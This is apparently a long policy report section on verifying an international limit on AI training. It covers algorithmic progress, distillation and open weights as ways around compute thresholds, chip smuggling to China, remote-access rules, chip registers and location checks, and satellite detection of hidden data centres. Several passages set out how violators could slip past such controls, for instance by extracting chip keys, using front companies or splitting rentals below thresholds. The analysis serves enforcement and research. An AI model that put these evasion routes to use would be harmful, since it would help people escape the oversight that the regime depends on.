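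The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at the research group Epoch AI, who looked at how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so this measure mostly leaves out later training, which has since made models much better at mathematics, programming and using software.

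*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured performance on tests instead. Any single test is useful for only a short time, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They rated each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model's expected score depended on the gap between the two and was 50% when they were equal. This let them compare models that had never been given the same test. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was higher than the earlier one, though they describe it as broadly consistent with previous work.

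The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, first author on MIRI's draft treaty, who looked in 2025 at how quickly developers catch up with scores that other models have already reached. Developers catch up by using better data and imitating stronger models, as well as by improving the algorithms themselves. They may also work to do well on popular tests, which makes a small model look closer to a large one than it is.

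Small differences in the data also produce large differences in the estimated rate of progress. Suppose that a year of better methods raises the score of a model trained with fixed compute by g points, and that using ten times more compute raises it by a points. A year of progress is then worth a factor of 10<sup>g/a</sup> in compute. Because a is in the exponent, a researcher who overestimates it by a factor of two will report a factor of 3 per year when the true factor is 9. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so such errors are easy to make.

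The broader measure is probably more relevant to enforcement, because a violator would use every available shortcut. But part of the catch-up rate depends on someone else having already built the stronger model, so it is a weaker guide to how little computing power a violator would need to build something new. A factor of 3 looks too optimistic for planning, while 60 may be too high once the leading developers have stopped.

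If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln(1000)/ln(r) years to fall a thousandfold. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction (r) | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough | Years until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

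By the first of these dates, a project that once required 100,000 chips for 289 days would require 1,000 chips for 29 days. By the second, 16 chips could finish it in less than three weeks. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at a constant rate for that long, but the computing power needed is not obviously close to a minimum. People learn from far less text than language models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods are possible.

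Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 when it appeared in 2017, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. Enforcers could prepare for a steady decline, but another jump like that might suddenly leave their threshold far too high, and they might not hear about it if the inventor kept it secret.

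### Ways around a training threshold

A developer can also use distillation to get a capable model without doing most of the training itself. A stronger model, called the teacher, answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the developer trains a cheaper model, called the student, to produce similar answers. The student doesn't have to learn by trial and error what the teacher has already learned.

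In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with its R1 model, using about 800,000 examples to train several smaller models that other companies had published. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and science tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training this model on them once took about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP by the rule of thumb, or 22 chip-days. That is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in the four proposals.

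Regulators could respond by also counting the teacher's compute. *Keep the Future Human* suggests adding up all the computation that could have influenced a model, including the computation used to produce its training data. If another AI generated the data, that AI's training counts too, and so on back until a person has made a significant change to the material. Under this rule, the student of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP teacher would count as above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from. They can't tell that from a file of questions and answers, and anyone who collects text from the web now picks up a lot of AI output unintentionally.

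Distillation also requires a teacher model, so nobody can distil a dangerous model until someone has trained one, though further training can sometimes make a student model stronger than its teacher. Distillation is therefore a greater threat to licensing schemes, which let approved companies build very strong models, than to a ban that takes effect before such models exist.

A second method is to start from open weights, which are model weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The 32-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's experiment began as a Qwen model that Alibaba had already pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. That pre-training took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than three times Scher and colleagues' limit, and DeepSeek didn't have to repeat any of it.

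For this reason their treaty has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running weights that are already public, so they aim only to prevent large modifications. The limit would still allow someone to train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly 240 billion more tokens, far more than most fine-tuning involves. Anything above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval, but 16 chips outside any declared facility could do the full 10<sup>23</sup> in about six months. A violator with stolen weights could also start from a better model than the public ones.

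A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use more compute to run it. The model might reason at length before answering, or produce hundreds of attempts from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model has to answer immediately, but only 10<sup>24</sup> if it can use more compute during inference. Extra inference compute helps most on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Ansari found that none of the main thresholds in the EU, the United States or Britain takes inference into account.

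The user needs the extra compute again for each new problem. That probably helps enforcers against anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model, because doing so takes a large cluster, which Barnett notes the regime would already be monitoring. It helps much less against someone who wants a few good answers about a pathogen. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so one of these models would fit.

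All three methods become much more dangerous once a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues say this is why governments should act early. Their treaty controls training but not the use of existing models, and they expect that controlling use too would require much more intrusive inspections.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the threshold as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have their expert panel lower it whenever a new model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. They would also leave a wide safety margin, because tests miss things. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China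 both agreed to keep it.

Ansari cites researchers who recommend raising the EU's reporting threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That makes sense for a rule aimed at the leading developers, since a fixed threshold would cover more companies each year as ordinary models passed it. But a ban's threshold has to fall with the least compute that could produce a dangerous system. If negotiators turned today's reporting thresholds into bans, they would adopt numbers that officials had good reason to raise for a different purpose.

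Lowering the threshold also solves only half the problem. Barnett distinguishes monitored clusters, where inspectors can apply a new threshold the next day, from small clusters that nobody monitors. To cover the small clusters, the regime has to find and register ever smaller sets of chips. It can't assume that each set is in one place, because developers are learning to spread training over many sites. Scher and colleagues write that if progress continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

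### Relying on stronger defenders

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same trend. Large developers can use the better methods too, and they have far more chips. By the time a small group can train a model that once took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the leading companies should have models several years more advanced, which could find and fix software flaws or speed up vaccine development. Society could then tolerate the spread of older models, so enforcers would only have to delay it.

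Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even if defenders eventually win, they may be too late, since attackers can use a model that finds software flaws against a hospital or a power company before the operator has installed the repairs. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Defenders with better models seem well placed in computer security, where they can repair programs quickly once they know of a flaw. They have less of an advantage against a new disease, because factories still have to make the vaccine and people still have to take it.

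The hopeful argument also depends on law-abiding developers continuing to advance the frontier, which a ban would stop. Defenders would keep the best models from before the ban and could run them on far more chips than a violator has, but a violator who kept improving its methods would gradually catch up. Governments that rely on stronger defenders therefore need a licensing system that lets some developers continue, and must accept the risks from those developers' models.

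### Restricting research

Supporters of a long halt would instead try to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on methods for training outside monitored facilities. Officials would class each topic as prohibited or controlled (allowed under supervision). Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

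If this slowed the yearly fall in the computing power needed from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a thousandfold fall would take 17 years instead of 6.3. But a single secret discovery as important as the transformer would shorten that by almost five years.

The authors argue that enforcement is feasible because few people do this kind of work. They counted about 2,700 names in the published credits of six leading models and estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. The essential people may number in the hundreds. Governments could interview these staff, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation. They could also pay researchers to do something else, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists after 1991.

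That estimate may be too optimistic. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Ideas are also harder to contain than people, as the US government found with encryption. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Restrictions on AI research would have to cover much more, since most of the field's basic methods are already public and its results have many ordinary uses.

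Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that they support it only because a limit on compute would fail without it. Barnett agrees that some restrictions would probably be necessary for any halt longer than a few months. Both accept that verification would have gaps. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its secret research programmes too. Work on a completely different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

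The plan also assumes that the supply of human researchers limits progress. OpenAI has said it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Once a model can do that work, inspectors would learn much less about how fast training methods were improving by interviewing a few thousand scientists. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips to run it could also continue the research in secret.

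## Keeping track of AI chips

A limit on training works only if enforcers know who has the chips. Tracking chips is fairly easy when they are new, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, but it gets harder with each sale. The best evidence of this difficulty is that several hundred thousand of the United States' most advanced chips have probably reached China, even though it has tried to keep them out since 2022.

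### From the factory to the server

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only established maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It ships around 50 of them a year. Each is about the size of a bus and costs roughly $200 million, and ASML's engineers install and service it, so moving one in secret would be very difficult. Enforcers can use a count of these machines to estimate how many chips a country could make, but not to find out who received the chips.

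TSMC uses the machines to print processors on silicon discs called wafers, each of which holds about 60 processors the size of the H100's. It then joins each processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (five for an H100), a step called packaging. Almost all of this very fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An inspector could therefore check the number of finished chips against two separate records, one of the wafers that entered the factory and one of the memory that the three suppliers delivered. Packaging is probably also the best stage at which to register chips, because nearly every advanced AI chip goes through one of a few packaging plants and leaves as a finished product.

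The accounts would have to be precise, since 10,000 H100s come from fewer than 200 wafers if most of the chips work. Some chips in every batch fail testing, and a dishonest manager could record working chips as scrap, so inspectors would have to watch the rejects being destroyed.

A factory may also not know who its real customer is. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made processor that matched Sophgo's order was found inside a Huawei AI chip. US rules bar Huawei from buying such processors. They also now presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. A November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to show otherwise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

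Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte then build the chips into servers, often eight to a server or 72 to a rack. They record serial numbers and know who first buys the servers. Most of these customers are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest includes chips that go to smaller cloud companies, distributors and resellers, where they tend to become hard to trace.

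A rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. Its maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, said that the rack should not have been there and that it did not know how it got there, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and said that it had shipped the racks under an export licence. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) adds that Chinese financing records list such a rack as security for a $14 million loan. The serial numbers identified the buyer, but only about a year after the sale, because a serial number can't alert anyone when a rack is moved.

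### How many chips have reached China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia, because they are made with American technology.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute at the central estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

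Epoch made this estimate in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so counting smuggled chips at either point should give roughly the same total.

To estimate departures, the researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total had been detected. The result was about 530,000.

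For the sales estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some selling dozens of chips a month and others thousands at a time. Epoch assumed that about four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so it scaled the total up to about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

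The weakest number in this calculation is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch based its central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. If the known cases involved 200,000 chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at 10%.

The list of cases is also less solid than its length suggests, because almost 90% of the chips come from two unproven cases. One is the alleged Supermicro scheme, which is before the courts. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

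In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's estimate for that year is close, at 169,000, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch borrowed much of its method for counting sales from them. Most of the later increase comes from 2025, when Epoch thinks smugglers moved 280,000 chips, about half of them from Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell generation.

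Customs records offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Exporters who need a permit have a reason to mislabel the goods, but importers in China have much less reason to, because selling restricted chips is legal there. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone, but this gap is very large. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. That is well within Epoch's range for a single route, though some of these servers may also appear in its list of cases.

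A more recent and higher figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

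### How the smugglers work

The only convictions among these prosecutions come from an American investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

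In the same investigation, prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. Both had pleaded not guilty as of March 2026, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, and the chips were allegedly described in export papers as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly told the people inspecting the goods not to mention China as the destination. On the day Hsu's guilty plea became public, the US government announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the models in the case, and dealers could soon apply to ship it legally.

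In November 2025 prosecutors charged four more people, all living in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Fortune (2025) described the alleged route as running from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China.

The Supermicro case is far larger. In March 2026 the authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and accused him and colleagues of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* summarises the charges, which allege that they used false documents, and dummy equipment to satisfy auditors. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but specifies only $510 million worth that did. If the charges are true, the people diverting the chips worked for the company that was supposed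 to check its customers.

Malaysia has appeared in most of these cases, and since 2025 it has required permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American chips. On October 15, 2026, customs officers at the country's main airport seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electrical components. They linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

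Small shipments are presumably harder to catch. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total, or on average about the price of one eight-chip server each. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips through little-known suppliers, as part of larger contracts.

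Investigators often learn about smuggling long after it happens. Epoch notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments, which is one reason it assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illegal trades. A late discovery is still useful to a prosecutor, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a ban, because the owner of the chips may already have finished training a banned model.

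### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence to buy such chips even for a subsidiary abroad, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but it could still rent them from someone else.

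In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data instead of sending it over the internet. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025). Even a perfect record of every chip's location would not have revealed such a plan.

The new American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers of restricted chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other countries. The rule doesn't ban renting as such. Data centres that already serve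 such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sellers also need a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to companies with American headquarters.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about a year on that many chips, so the rule obstructs Chinese companies that want to train a frontier model in a foreign data centre. But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would prohibit, would take only 38 days.

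Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one if they share work as a single system. Other data centres apparently count separately, so a customer could rent a little less than the limit at each of several, though training across them would be slower and more awkward. A supplier also has to know who the customer is, which gives Chinese companies a reason to rent through a front company.

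The rule has already affected business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud contracts delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. But a data centre that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to obey, because the main threat is being unable to buy more.

Rented chips would probably be less of a problem for an international ban than for export controls. The chips sit in a known building whose owner keeps records of its customers, and an agreement could make the owner responsible for what those customers run. Rented chips are difficult to control under American rules because those rules focus on the customer's nationality, whereas a ban would apply to everyone.

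### Registers, location checks and inspectors

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a chip register that would work much like a car register. The packaging plant would record each chip's identity, every sale would update its owner and location, and owners would periodically confirm that they still had it. Resellers could no longer pass chips on without telling anyone. A register would reveal discrepancies like the Megaspeed shortfall, possibly within months. But it contains only what people report, and if a chip goes missing, it shows who had the chip last but enforcers still have to find it. The register would also initially lack the many chips that smugglers had already moved.

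Location verification would reduce the reliance on owners' reports. A trusted computer sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip can be at most 150 km away for each thousandth of a second it takes to reply, because signals can't travel faster than light. A chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within five thousandths of a second must be within 750 km, so it can't be in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away. Light would take 25 thousandths of a second to make that round trip. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed requiring some form of location verification for exported chips.

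The test fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and puts it in a small device in Malaysia, which could then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Enforcers would know that it had stopped responding, but not where it was or whether it had broken. To deter this, manufacturers could build chips that stop working without regular permission. Older chips wouldn't have this feature unless a software update could add it, and owners might resist a feature that would let a foreign government, or a hacker who had broken into the system, turn off their data centres.

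Location checks are also better suited to enforcing export controls than to enforcing a ban. They can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what American officials want to know. Under a ban, the hidden cluster might be only 20 km from the declared data centre where the chips belong. Light makes that round trip in just over a tenth of a millisecond, and ordinary variation in network delays would usually hide such a small difference.

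Sellers can also check their customers before shipping chips. In January 2026 the US government published conditions in the Federal Register for licences to sell some chips to China. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, applicants must list remote users from China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment to confirm what the chips can do. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A cloud company could meet that target and still give Chinese customers access to thousands of chips.

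These checks depend on the seller wanting to find a problem. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough that Nvidia visited to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch counts those chips as smuggled. Company ownership can also be hard to establish. C4ADS describes a web of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China.

More inspectors would help with the largest cases. If 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips were missing and an inspector asked to see ten chosen at random from the register, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the ten was missing. The inspector would have to read each chip's identity electronically, because companies have allegedly used dummy servers to deceive auditors. The inspector would also need the right to visit soon after the sale. Inspections would be much less effective against a dealer who buys 50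 chips, sells them and closes the company before anyone comes.

### How much leakage a ban could tolerate

The estimated 660,000 leaked chips are about 3% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025, but they are enough for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which even the most permissive bans that governments might adopt would prohibit. A run of that size takes about 29 million chip-days, so 660,000 chips working together could finish it in 44 days. The low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 chips, could finish it in 100.

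Export controls can be worthwhile despite this, because their main purpose is to slow a rival. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling has narrowed this gap but not closed it. Each chip that the controls keep out still makes Chinese developers a little slower or their work a little more expensive, and smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. A ban, however, fails completely if one group gathers enough chips to finish one forbidden run. The table gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to finish such a run in 100 days.

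| Ban on training runs above | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 289,000 | 1.4% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 28,900 | 0.14% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,890 | 0.014% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 289 | 0.0014% |

A system that kept track of 99.9% of the chips would be extraordinarily good by the standards of export control, but it would still lose 20,000, enough for seven runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The system would also have to improve every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third, the number of chips that could be lost without serious risk would also fall to a third. As a share of all chips, it would fall further because the total keeps growing.

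The strongest reason to think this is too pessimistic is that the smuggled chips are spread among many companies and universities. They include several generations of hardware, and most are presumably doing ordinary commercial work. To use all 660,000 for one run, someone would have to buy them, link them with fast cables and supply several hundred megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. A secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on smuggled chips is therefore unlikely today.

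This is much less reassuring if the limit is lower. According to Epoch, one dealer told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. If those were H100s, an order of 200 to 300 would be about enough for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, and the order of 2,000 could reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about five months. A single order could therefore be enough to exceed the strictest proposed limits, without anyone having to pool chips.

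China now has no reason to help enforce American export controls, and its companies can sell smuggled chips openly and even borrow money against them. If it joined an agreement, it would have to make undeclared chips illegal, and it could enforce the ban with its own police and the customs records that already show the servers arriving. Most buyers could also get chips legally by putting them in a declared facility, so they would no longer pay a smuggler's price. Smuggling would probably shrink to a small fraction of its present size. The remaining customers would mostly be people who wanted to hide what they were doing, so each diverted chip would be more worrying than it is now.

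Registering every new chip would not show how many chips each country already had when the agreement began. The low and high ends of Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips are 1.3 million apart, so American officials could not tell from such estimates if China left 300,000 chips out of its declaration. China's own factories add to the uncertainty, because they use older machines and are outside the supply chain that American officials can follow. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but if Nvidia makes 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that is 400,000. China would have a similar reason to doubt the United States. If about 14 million of the world's chips are in the United States, an American declaration that was 98% complete would leave out 280,000.

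## Finding hidden clusters

Enforcers would have to find undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that hold them. Chips need electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, and someone has to buy the equipment, prepare a site and keep everything running. All of this makes a frontier developer's cluster easy to notice, but 100 chips are only about as noticeable as a small supermarket.

### What gives a data centre away

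Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw a constant load of about 10 megawatts (MW), all of which the building must remove as heat. At least some of the cooling equipment is usually outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how an analyst can recognise a data centre from above. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look much the same, but it has lorries and loading areas along its edges, where a data centre tends to have rows of backup generators. Cooling towers stand in blocks with large round fans on top. The substation is a flat concrete lot full of steel frames and transformers. An analyst can recognise most of these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less.

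Epoch AI uses these signs to estimate how much computing power a site holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and earlier work, then study the images alongside building permits and company disclosures. They count the cooling units to estimate roughly how much heat the site produces, and from that its power use and number of chips. For Colossus, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI with about 200,000 chips, this method gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that the true cooling capacity could be double the estimate or half of it. Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* points to coloured streaks left by moving fan blades in an image of a Meta data centre with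 the computing power of about 151,000 H100 chips.

Sites are easiest to assess from images during construction. Images of Ajman in the United Arab Emirates showed construction yards in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced a data centre there. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structure was complete, but an image from that month showed parts of the foundations were still missing. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus data centre, and the Federation of American Scientists says permits covered 15.

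The analysts in these cases already knew where to look, unlike someone searching for a hidden cluster. The Federation's analyst doubts that imagery alone is enough to find even very large data centres, because many of the buildings are too generic. Searchers would therefore need other sources to locate possible sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the files of companies that sell specialised data-centre equipment, along with news reports and social media posts about construction. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites.

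### How the signs fade with size

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws around 100 MW. It needs its own substation or power plant and a lot of cooling equipment, and the site can cover dozens of football fields. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a cluster difficult to hide, though they don't rule out that someone could do it.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building as small as 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, and the cooling plant becomes the main clue. A 10 MW site typically has tall cooling towers standing on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, equipment that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that 3% is still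 well over 100,000. A cluster stands out because its towers are large for the building.

Electricity records are of limited help at this size. Data centres run day and night, which distinguishes their power use from that of most businesses, but not from that of aluminium smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably too few because its sources missed many in China.

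A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1 MW of power, similar to a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long metal boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

An entire installation with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and millions of ordinary customers each use as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten find no outward sign that would distinguish it.

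Better cameras are of limited help. An aircraft can photograph details a centimetre across, but only on the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let it fly over. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Heat-sensing satellites may help. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on data centres. The images would show that a building was warm, but other buildings, such as bakeries, are warm too.

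All these methods depend on how much power a cluster uses, and the amount of computing per megawatt keeps rising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site built three years from now could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A reliable register of new chips would stop this trend from helping violators, because hidden clusters would have to use old hardware. Any delay in reaching an agreement makes the hidden stock more efficient and so easier to hide.

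### The test behind the 10,000-chip limit

The claim that satellites can find clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, a program for recognising data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

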